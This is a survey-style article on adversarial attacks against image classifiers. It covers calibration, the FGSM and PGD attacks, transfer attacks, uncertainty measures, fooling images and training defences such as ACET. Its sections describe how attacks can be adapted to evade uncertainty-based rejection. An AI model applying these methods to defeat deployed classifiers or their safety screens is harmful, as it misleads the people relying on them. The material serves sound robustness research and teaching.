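# Adversarial attacks on overconfident and uncertainty-aware neural networks

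## Confidence, uncertainty and adversarial inputs

An adversarial attack on a neural network is a deliberate change to the network's input that makes it give a wrong answer. In image recognition, where much of the research began, the change can be so small that a person comparing the two pictures sees no difference. The network often gives its wrong answer with high confidence, so a user who relies on confidence to catch mistakes gets no warning. Researchers therefore proposed models that also estimate their uncertainty and decline to answer when it is high. Attackers then targeted the uncertainty estimate as well. In this field, confidence and uncertainty have narrower, more precise meanings than in everyday use, and much of the later dispute is about those definitions.

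### Confidence and calibration

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. For each input the network computes one number per class, called a logit, which can be positive or negative and has no natural unit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for fox. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which add up to about 11.2, and dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The classifier predicts cat with a confidence of 0.66, where confidence is the probability it gives to the class it predicts. Doubling all three logits keeps the ranking the same but raises the confidence to 0.86.

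Nothing in this arithmetic guarantees that 0.66 corresponds to any real frequency of being right. Whether it does is a question of calibration, for which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the standard formulation. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. In symbols, with Ŷ the predicted class, Y the true one and P̂ the confidence:

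P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

A classifier is overconfident when its confidence exceeds the rate at which predictions made with that confidence are correct. Expected calibration error, the usual summary measure, groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. For example, suppose 60 of 100 predictions have a confidence of 0.95 and 48 of them are correct (80%), while the other 40 have a confidence of 0.70 and 28 are correct (70%). The gap is 0.15 in the first bin and zero in the second, so the error is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

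In 2017 Guo and colleagues compared an older five-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The deeper one was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. Their fix, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by a single number T, chosen on held-out data. With T = 2, the confidence for the cat image above drops from 0.66 to 0.50, but the predicted class is still cat. Because predictions don't change, the method has no effect on accuracy, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes. The 2017 finding is now somewhat dated. In the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) report that newer networks are often better calibrated without any correction.

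Even perfect calibration guarantees little about how a classifier behaves under attack. The probability in the definition of calibration is an average over inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test data, which an attacker's inputs are not. A classifier could be right on exactly 80% of the ordinary images it classifies with confidence 0.8 and still be wrong, with confidence 0.99, on every image an attacker prepares.

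### Adversarial examples as an optimisation problem

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose, within a stated limit, so that the model errs. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the vocabulary that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes for the field, class this as an evasion attack. The attacker leaves the trained model alone and alters only what goes into it. (Poisoning attacks, by contrast, interfere with training.)

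The early formal statement in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) looked for the smallest change r that makes a classifier f output a label l of the attacker's choosing:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r still between 0 and 1

Here ‖r‖₂ is ordinary Euclidean length. Solving this exactly is hard for a neural network, so the paper settled for an approximate solver. Most later work turns the problem round, fixing the size of the change and asking how much damage fits inside it. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, write it as

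maximise L(ŷ(x + η), y) over all η with ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε

where x is the original input, y its true label, η the change and ŷ the classifier's output. L is the loss, usually the cross-entropy, which for a single example is minus the logarithm of the probability on the true class. If the true class has probability 0.66 the loss is 0.42; if the attacker can push that down to 0.01, the loss is 4.6. The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The norm ‖η‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, so the attacker may alter every pixel but none of them by more than ε.

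That constraint is a proxy for whether a person would still give the picture its original label, which is harder to define formally. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used the same constraint in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and called broader notions of perceptual similarity an important direction for research. Budgets are also not comparable across datasets. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white, a person can still read a digit after each pixel changes by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Attacks on colour photographs work with much smaller changes.

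#### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the cheapest widely used attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L)

The gradient ∇ₓ L gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. A single backward pass computes it, using the same procedure as training. If the loss were linear near x, moving every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss would increase it as much as the budget allows, and the sign of the gradient gives that direction. With three pixels, a gradient of (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and ε = 0.1, the change is (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1) and the predicted rise in loss is 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.08. Random noise of the same size changes the loss very little by comparison, because its positive and negative effects on the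 loss cancel on average. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label uses the loss for that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

In early tests on MNIST with ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues drove a simple softmax classifier to an error rate of 99.9%, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A deeper network had a lower error rate (89.4%) but a higher average confidence (97.6%). On CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs, another network of the deeper type misclassified 87.15% of the altered images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. These 2014 figures are for small networks with no defence, but they showed that errors could come with high confidence, which users take as a sign of reliability.

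#### Many steps: projected gradient descent

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM trades strength for speed, and that many small steps give better results than one large one. Because the loss is not linear, the gradient at x can be a poor guide at a distance ε from x. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) describes a simple fix, which is to take small steps, recompute the gradient before each one, and after each one clip any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. Each step in that paper changed each pixel by 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, and the attack took ten steps when ε was 8.

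Mądry and colleagues treated this procedure as projected gradient descent, or PGD, now the standard test:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xᵗ, y)) )

The step size is α, and Π is the projection that returns the point to the allowed region around x, which under the ‖η‖∞ limit means clipping. FGSM is the case of a single step with α = ε. Mądry and colleagues also started PGD from random points inside the region, since a single start may lead only to a poor local maximum. They ran it from 100,000 random starts for each of five test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They did not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss, so surviving PGD is strong evidence of a model's robustness but not proof. The same paper defined the defender's problem as choosing the weights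 that minimise the maximum loss an attacker can cause. In practice this means training on attacked inputs, which is called adversarial training.

#### What the attacker knows

Both methods use the gradient, and computing it requires access to the model. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge and at most can submit inputs and see the resulting labels or confidences. Gray-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. Black-box attackers often build an adversarial example against a model of their own and send it to the target. This is called a transfer attack, and it works because different networks tend to fail on the same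 altered inputs. Attacks are more effective when the attacker knows more about the model. The best CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% against black-box and transfer attacks.

White-box conditions are meant to find the worst case, so they include knowledge of any defence. An attack designed with that knowledge is an adaptive attack. For example, if a system screens its inputs with an uncertainty score, an adaptive attacker includes the score in the objective instead of running PGD on the loss alone.

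### Two kinds of uncertainty

A predicted probability of 0.5 can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, as when a scrawled digit could be a 1 or a 7. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, illustrate it with a fair coin. A model trained on a million tosses should still give heads a probability of 0.5, and another million tosses will not change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data of the right kind would remove it. It shows up as disagreement among plausible models that all fit the training data but make different predictions on an input unlike anything in it.

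Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between the two kinds of uncertainty a modelling convention, not a property of the data, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the features and class of models chosen.

To measure the two, take M plausible models, let pₘ be the class probabilities from model m for an input x, and let p̄ be their average. The entropy of a set of probabilities p is

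H[p] = −Σₖ p(k) ln p(k)

which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes share it equally. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Predictive entropy is H[p̄], the entropy of the averaged prediction, and it measures total uncertainty. Mutual information is what remains after subtracting the average entropy of the individual models:

MI = H[p̄] − (1/M) Σₘ H[pₘ]

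The subtracted term represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the remainder, the mutual information, represents epistemic uncertainty. If every model gives the same probabilities, the two terms are equal and the mutual information is zero, however uncertain their predictions are. In information theory, this quantity is the expected amount of information that the true label of x would provide about the model's weights.

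With two models and two classes, three situations cover most of what matters.

| Model 1 | Model 2 | Predictive entropy (nats) | Average entropy of the models | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 99/1 | 1/99 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 99/1, wrong class | 99/1, wrong class | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

In the first row, both models assign equal probability to the two classes. Predictive entropy is at its two-class maximum, ln 2, and mutual information is zero. The second row has the same average prediction, so predictive entropy alone cannot distinguish it from the first. But each model is nearly certain of a different class, so almost all of the uncertainty is epistemic. In the third row, both models are confident in the same wrong class, and every uncertainty measure is low. An attacker wants this result, while defenders who use uncertainty to detect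 attacks hope that altered inputs will produce the disagreement in the second row.

Smith and Gal point out that mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, because entropy is never negative. An attacker who gets the averaged prediction close to 100% for a wrong class therefore forces both measures down, even without targeting mutual information.

Gillis and Trappenberg relay an objection that mutual information can understate disagreement when the individual models are unsure. For example, if one model gives two classes probabilities of 60% and 40% and another gives them 40% and 60%, the models predict different classes, but the mutual information is only 0.02 nats.

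### Where the plausible models come from

An ordinary network has one fixed set of weights, so it produces one prediction per input and its mutual information is always zero. Softmax entropy is the only one of these measures available from it. Methods that improve on this differ mainly in how they produce a spread of predictions.

A Bayesian neural network replaces the single set of weights with a probability distribution over weights. Training data updates a prior distribution into a posterior, and the network averages its predictions over that posterior. The posterior of a neural network can't be computed exactly, so practitioners approximate it. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo generates a long chain of weight settings that, given enough time, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Feng and colleagues describe it as the gold standard, but say it is limited in practice to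 networks of a few hundred thousand parameters. Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions, often an independent bell curve for each weight, and finds the member closest to the posterior. It scales to large networks but is not guaranteed to reach the true posterior.

Monte Carlo dropout takes even less compute. Dropout switches off random units during training, and Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on at test time. Running the same input several times (20 times in one of Smith and Gal's experiments) then gives slightly different predictions, which serve as the sample of models. A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting weights, without Bayesian methods. It commonly uses five networks, which take five times the compute of one.

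Two other methods need only one network. The first uses an approximate Gaussian process as the network's last layer. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which nearby inputs get similar outputs, so uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. The second, an evidential network, outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution in a single pass. This is a distribution over sets of class probabilities. Parameters of (1, 1) and (50, 50) both average to 50/50, but the small total in the first means the network has little evidence about the input, while the large total in the second means it has strong evidence that the input is ambiguous.

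Several of these methods give a different output each time they run, which complicates an attack. A gradient from one random pass may point somewhere unhelpful for the next. The accepted answer, according to Feng and colleagues, is to average the predictions first and attack the loss of that average:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(E[ŷ(x)], y))

Here E is the average over the model's randomness. Some evaluations average the gradients of the separate losses instead. For the usual loss functions, this makes the attack weaker and can make the defence look stronger than it is.

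### Answering and abstaining

An uncertainty estimate offers protection only if the system responds when uncertainty is high. Here, an uncertainty-aware model is one whose predictions are accepted or rejected based on its uncertainty estimate. The standard approach is selective prediction, in which the designer chooses an uncertainty score s(x) and a threshold τ. The system answers when s(x) ≤ τ and otherwise abstains, perhaps passing the case to a person. Raising τ increases coverage, the share of inputs that get an answer, but usually lets in more errors. Researchers therefore tend to report accuracy over a range of thresholds.

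The choice of score matters as much as the threshold. With predictive entropy and τ = 0.5, a system would abstain on the first two rows of the table. With mutual information and τ = 0.3, it would abstain only on the second. Both versions would answer the third row incorrectly. An attacker can also cause the opposite error by pushing the uncertainty of a correct prediction above τ, so that the system abstains when it should answer.

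Selective prediction is also meant to catch out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data and may not belong to any listed class. A digit classifier that receives a picture of a shoe still has to divide its probability among the ten digits. Smith and Gal discuss an extreme case, meaningless images that a network assigns to a class with high confidence. Such images resemble no training example, so a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty should be high on them, but in their experiments with dropout they found regions where it was not. An uncertainty gap is a region like this, where the model's answer is wrong or meaningless and its reported uncertainty is low.

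## Why standard classifiers are confidently wrong

A standard classifier can be confidently wrong on two kinds of input. The first is an ordinary input with a change too small to notice, which can turn a confident right answer into a confident wrong one. The second is an input far from all the training data, which the network can confidently label even though it belongs to no class. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) identifies both adversarial changes and out-of-distribution data as conditions under which deep learning models still make overconfident predictions.

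Classifiers can be confidently wrong about both slightly altered photographs and random noise images, but the distances involved are very different. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing every number by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 1.7. Two images of uniform random noise are typically about 23 apart. An explanation of errors at a distance of 1.7 may not hold at 23, and a remedy for noise images may do little for altered photographs.

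### Confident errors close to a real input

#### What the attacker maximises

Part of the confidence comes from the attack itself. At the boundary between two classes, the top two probabilities are equal, so confidence is at most 50%. An attacker who looks for the smallest change that flips the label will end up near this boundary, where the model makes the error with low confidence. An attacker who maximises the cross-entropy loss within a fixed perturbation budget will continue past the boundary into the wrong class's region, because the loss keeps rising as the true class's probability approaches zero.

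With two classes, lowering the true class's probability raises the wrong class's probability by the same amount. An attack that reduces the true class to 1% therefore produces an error with 99% confidence and an entropy of only 0.056 nats. With ten classes, the error need not be confident, because the other 99% could spread evenly over the nine wrong labels at 11% each. The entropy would then be 2.23 nats, close to the maximum of 2.30.

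The softmax function makes such an even spread unlikely. The derivative of the loss with respect to a wrong class's logit equals that class's current probability. If one wrong class has reached 30% and another 3%, the next step of the attack gives ten times as much weight to raising the first class's logit. The leading wrong class therefore tends to pull further ahead of the rest, though not always, because each change to the pixels moves all the logits at once.

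In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) attacked a six-layer CIFAR-10 network with PGD. Its accuracy fell from 90.7% to 5.0%, and its wrong answers had low entropy. To illustrate, they contrast probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98 (an entropy of 0.11 nats) with 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 (1.09 nats). The attack's Euclidean budget of 7.0 was generous, about four times the length of an 8/255 change to every value. Other researchers have seen entropy fall under attack in CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

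The same experiment included a network trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward whenever a randomly sampled label was correct. Its errors under PGD had higher entropy, and it kept 56% accuracy. But its gradients were small and changed direction from one step to the next, so the attack made little progress. Under one of the stronger attacks in AutoAttack, a standard test suite, its advantage nearly disappeared (16.7% accuracy against 15.4%). High entropy under attack may therefore mean only that the attack has not converged.

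#### Small changes that add up

The objective explains where an attack is heading but not why such a small budget gets it there. Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation based on the arithmetic of long sums. Take a linear score w·x, with one weight for each pixel value. Its gradient is w itself, so the strongest change within the budget is the FGSM step, ε · sign(w). With n pixel values and weights of average size m, the score then moves by

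ε · m · n

The limit on each pixel stays the same however many pixels there are, while the total grows with their number.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Define the logit margin as the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, so that a positive margin means a correct answer. Suppose there are two classes, the image has 3,072 values, the margin's gradient has an average magnitude of 0.1 per value, and ε is 8/255. If the network is linear over that range, the attacker can lower the margin by 8/255 × 0.1 × 3,072, or about 9.6. If the margin starts at 4.0, the network has 98% confidence in the right class. After the attack, the margin is −5.6 and the network has 99.6% confidence in the wrong class.

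If each value instead moves up or down by ε at random, and every gradient has size 0.1, the margin typically shifts by only about 0.17. The attacker's shift is 55 times larger, because a sum of random signs grows only with the square root of the number of terms. A network can therefore pass every test with random noise and still fail completely against a change of the same size chosen by an attacker.

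The calculation also runs in reverse. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, gives the change that exactly reverses a linear score, which alters each value by

2|w·x| / ‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. In the invented case this comes to 8/307, or 0.026, about 6.6 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. Changes of that size turn 98% confidence in the right class into 98% confidence in the wrong one. The textbook also considers when such an input really is adversarial, since the true label has to stay the same. If the true boundary is linear too, the input must lie further from it than from the classifier's own boundary.

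The clearest evidence comes from a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of them. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. The evidence for deep networks is less direct. Engineers favour components such as the ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero, because networks built from nearly linear parts are easier to train. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an MNIST image steadily along the FGSM direction, the logits changed in visibly straight segments, the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε, and the predictions grew more extreme. More recently, Zou and colleagues found that gradients at consecutive attack steps in their conventionally trained network had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1.0 would mean exactly the same direction).

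If networks trained on the same data all resemble the same linear classifier, they should make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with adversarial examples built against a deep network. A simple softmax classifier gave the same wrong label as the deep network in 84.6% of the cases where both erred, compared with 54.3% for a much less linear model. They also averaged the predictions of twelve networks to see whether individual errors would cancel out, but an attack on the whole group still produced a 91.1% error rate.

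*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called this account "currently generally accepted". However, the result in the invented case depends mostly on the average gradient of 0.1, and the argument doesn't explain why training should produce gradients that large relative to the margins. If the length of the weight vector stayed fixed as pixels were added, the shift would grow only with the square root of n. Real networks are also nonlinear within the perturbation budget, which is why PGD beats FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that linearity didn't account for all of the deep network's mistakes.

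A rival explanation does not depend on linearity. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built a simple synthetic dataset with many dimensions and proved an upper limit on the average distance from an input to the nearest misclassified one, given the model's error rate. The limit holds for any model, and the networks they trained came close to it. On that dataset, even a small rate of ordinary error means that a typical input is close to a misclassified one. However, the limit does not establish how confident the network will be in that misclassification.

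#### Logits that keep growing

The confidence an attack produces also depends on the scale of the logits, which ordinary training increases. With two classes, the loss on one example is ln(1 + e^(−margin)). This falls from 0.127 at a margin of 2 to 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8, but never reaches zero. As Guo and colleagues point out, once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the loss by raising the network's confidence, for instance by scaling up every logit by the same factor.

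In 2017 experiments by Guo and colleagues, calibration got worse as networks became deeper and wider. It improved with more weight decay, a penalty on large weights, even well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. Late in the training of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, the loss on test images got worse while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Anyone choosing the network by its accuracy would keep the later, more overconfident version. Guo and colleagues said they could not claim causality, and they measured calibration on ordinary test images, so the link to attacks is an inference.

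Halving all the logits in the invented case gives a margin of 2.0 before the attack and −2.8 after it, so the network goes from 88% confidence in the right class to 94% confidence in the wrong one. The label still flips at the same budget. Larger logits therefore make the error more confident, but they do not cause it.

Temperature scaling with T = 2 halves the logits, which lowers confidence on both attacked and clean images. With two classes, this doesn't change how inputs rank by confidence, so a system that adjusts its threshold to accept the same fraction of inputs will still reject the same ones.

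Weight decay doesn't remove the problem either. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used it on every network they trained because it is known to reduce overconfidence. Their conventionally trained networks still had an average confidence of at least 0.999 on PGD-attacked images from all four datasets. The attack budgets were large (0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for the colour images), so the result may not hold at 8/255.

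#### Changes that carry real evidence

The explanations so far treat the altered pixels as meaningless to anyone but the network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many of these changes carry information that really does predict the class. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

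E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if some agreement survives the worst change the attacker may make:

E[min over allowed η of y · f(x + η)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature helps predict the correct label on ordinary inputs, but small adversarial changes to the input can make it misleading. Standard training teaches a classifier to use any feature that improves accuracy, including patterns too faint for people to notice.

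To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that an existing network classified it as a different class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats, for example. They trained a fresh network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images. If the alterations were meaningless, the network should have done no better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. With the new labels chosen at random, it reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 95.3% after normal training. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it reached 87.9%.

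The alterations may also have nudged the visible features slightly towards the new labels, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that a small amount of accuracy can come from this leakage. The result of their second experiment is harder to explain by leakage. They gave every image of one class the same new label, so the visible features consistently predicted the wrong answer, and a network that relied on them would have mislabelled the ordinary test images. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10. They also built a training set limited to the features that an adversarially trained network used, and standard training on that set produced a network with considerable resistance to attack.

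This account also helps explain the high confidence. Suppose that one measurement, on the same scale as a pixel, averages +0.01 in class A and −0.01 in class B, with a standard deviation of 0.004. Its sign alone identifies the class 99.4% of the time. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move a typical A image from +0.01 to −0.021, which is lower than almost any real B image. The log-odds in favour of B are then 26.7, compared with 12.5 for a typical B image. A classifier whose probabilities are exactly right for real data will therefore be more confident about the attacked image than about a typical real one. Ilyas and colleagues prove a similar, general result for two classes with bell-shaped distributions, where vulnerability arises because the measure of distance that suits the data differs from the one that limits the attacker.

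Their relabelling experiments are the strongest evidence for any of these explanations, but they measured accuracy, so extending the results to confidence depends on arguments like the one above. The experiments also don't cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite a set of examples, constructed by Preetum Nakkiran, that don't use such features, and a new network can't learn to classify from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples adversarial bugs and describes them as blind spots of one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) grants that the theory explains well why attacks exist and why they transfer between models, though its title disputes the larger claim that adversarial examples are features.

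### Confident errors far from the training data

#### Fooling images

An input far from the training data has no correct label for an attacker to overturn. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that networks trained on ImageNet or MNIST would label with high confidence. They used gradient ascent, and also evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly alter a population of candidates and keep the higher-scoring ones. The resulting "fooling images" were unrecognisable to people, yet the networks labelled them as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence. For example, a network labelled white static as a lion.

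Finding inputs that make a network confidently wrong usually doesn't require an elaborate search. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 samples of random noise to an MNIST network and counted an error whenever any digit got a probability above 0.5. The error rate was 98.35%, with an average confidence of 92.8% on the errors. A simple softmax classifier did better but still failed on 59.8% of the samples, so the problem isn't limited to deep networks.

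Of the labels the MNIST network falsely assigned to noise, 45.3% were 5s and none were 8s. To get a particular class, Goodfellow and colleagues moved the noise one gradient step towards it. On CIFAR-10, a single attempt produced the chosen class 75.3% of the time on average, and 24.7% of the time for aeroplanes, the hardest class. About half of the noise values in the MNIST test were negative, which real pixel values cannot be, so part of that result concerns inputs that no camera could produce.

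#### Why distance raises confidence

Hein and colleagues proved that this behaviour is built into ReLU networks. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The theorem has one condition, that in no region do two classes have exactly the same weights. Then for almost every input x, and for every δ > 0 however small, there is a scaling factor α and a class k such that

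p(k | αx) ≥ 1 − δ

As α grows without limit, the network's confidence tends to 1.

The proof follows a straight ray from the origin through x. Because the regions are convex, the ray can't re-enter one it has left, and because there are only finitely many regions, it eventually stays in one. Within that region, each logit is a linear function of α. The logit with the largest slope eventually exceeds all the others by a growing margin. Softmax exponentiates that margin, so the confidence approaches 1. "Almost every" excludes only the rare directions in which two classes tie for the largest slope.

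Suppose the logits for two classes grow linearly with the input's distance from the origin, with slopes of 2 and 1 and no constant terms. At distance 1, the logits are 2 and 1, and the confidence is 73%. At distance 5, the logits are 10 and 5, and the confidence is 99.3%. The confidence rises because the input has moved farther out, even though it has not become more like the winning class.

Temperature scaling with T = 2 halves both slopes, so the network reaches 73% confidence at distance 2 and 99.3% at distance 10. Any fixed temperature only changes the distance at which a given confidence appears. Abstaining when confidence is low doesn't help, because confidence is highest on the most distant inputs. Hein and colleagues concluded that no adjustment to the outputs can fix the problem and that the architecture has to change.

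Radial-basis networks, or RBF networks, behave differently. Each of their units responds to one point in the input space, and its response fades as the input moves away:

fₖ(x) = Σₗ aₖₗ · exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

Here the xₗ are training points, the aₖₗ are learned weights and γ controls how fast the response fades with distance. All the logits approach zero far from every training point, so softmax gives each of the K classes a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues calculated that with ten classes, γ = 1 and a largest total difference of 100 between two classes' weights, every probability lies between 9% and 11% once the input is more than 2.64 from all the training data.

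The same property helps near the data. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a shallow RBF network on MNIST with ε = 0.25, it misclassified 55.4% of the images, but its average confidence on those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. It made no errors on the random-noise test. However, RBF units respond only near specific points and generalise poorly. The researchers also tried deeper networks with similar units, but every version that resisted attack had a high error rate on its training data.

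#### Where the theorem stops

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so multiplying an image by a large α produces something that is no longer an image. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover image classifiers. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until their networks reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 1.5 for the MNIST network and 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 one. When they clipped the values back to between 0 and 1, at least 98.7% of the noise images on each of the four datasets still had a confidence above 95%. The networks were therefore also overconfident within the valid pixel range, but this is an experimental finding that the proof does not guarantee.

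The theorem also does not explain errors close to a real input. It applies only once a ray has entered its last region, and an attack with a small budget may cross many regions without getting near that one. A network could in principle satisfy the theorem and still classify every slightly altered photograph correctly.

Architecture also affects how confident a classifier can become. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that layer normalisation, a component of most transformers, keeps the logits within fixed bounds, so confidence can't rise all the way to 1. Batch normalisation, which is common in image networks, doesn't bound the logits, because it sets its scale from the training data. Even the bound from layer normalisation is a weak guarantee, since with two classes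 a logit margin of 7 already gives 99.9% confidence.

#### Training for low confidence on noise

Since adjusting the outputs doesn't work, Hein and colleagues changed the training. Their method, adversarial confidence enhanced training or ACET, fills half of each training batch with noise images and penalises the network for being confident about them. For each noise image Z, an inner PGD attack first looks for the nearby image u with the highest confidence, and the network then learns to be unsure about that one. The full loss is

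average L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ · E[max over ‖u − Z‖∞ ≤ ε of maxₖ ln pₖ(u)]

with ε = 0.3 and λ = 1. They also tested a simpler version called CEDA, which uses the noise images as they are, without the inner attack. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the average confidence on different inputs was as follows.

| Input | Standard training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
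| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers (the SVHN dataset) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Attacked CIFAR-10 test images | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

ACET didn't reduce accuracy (the test error was 8.44%, compared with 8.87% for standard training), and it worked as intended on noise. CEDA's result shows that a network can have the lowest possible confidence on noise and near-total confidence on slightly altered noise, which tests reveal only if they deliberately search for such inputs. Neither method changed the results for CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much like the training images but belong to other classes.

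The average in the last row overstates how well ACET handles attacked photographs, which it never trained on. Hein and colleagues also calculated how often a random clean image has higher confidence than a random attacked one. For the CIFAR-10 network with ACET, the figure was 51.2%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Many attacked images must therefore have kept a confidence as high as that of clean ones. The figure was 77.8% for house numbers and 26.7% for CIFAR-100. Adversarial training, by contrast, directly targets the images near real inputs.

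The theorem still applies to networks trained with ACET. Scaling noise by a large enough factor always brought these networks to 99.9% confidence, although the median factor for MNIST rose from 1.5 to 3 × 10¹⁵. For CIFAR-100 it stayed at 9.9.

#### An extra class that wins at a distance

Adding a class for "none of the above" seems an obvious solution, but an ordinary extra class is just one more logit with its own slope, and it may not have the steepest one. Rashid and colleagues found a way to make sure that it wins. Let G(x) be the list of numbers that the network passes to its final layer. The ordinary logits are weighted sums of G(x), while the logit of the extra class uses the squares:

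z_extra = w · G(x)² + b, with every weight in w positive

Along a ray that leaves the data, the entries of G(x) and the ordinary logits grow in proportion to the distance. The extra logit grows with the square of the distance and eventually exceeds them. Rashid and colleagues proved that confidence in the original classes can't tend to 1 with this design, and that in almost every direction a ReLU network predicts the extra class far from the data. Their method, PreLoad, needs only one network, and developers can add it to an existing one by fine-tuning.

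The proof doesn't specify how far away the extra class overtakes the ordinary ones. In the earlier example with two classes of slopes 2 and 1, if G equals the distance t and the extra class has a logit of 0.1t² − 3, the network still has more than 99.99% confidence in the leading ordinary class at t = 10 and 95% at t = 20. The extra class overtakes it only at about t = 21.4. At shorter distances, the network's behavior depends on the learned weights, so Rashid and colleagues train the extra class on a separate collection of out-of-distribution images. They report strong results on both distant and realistic out-of-distribution inputs. The theorem doesn't cover an altered photograph well inside the crossover distance, and the network may label it with as much confidence as before.

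## The argument that uncertainty reveals adversarial inputs

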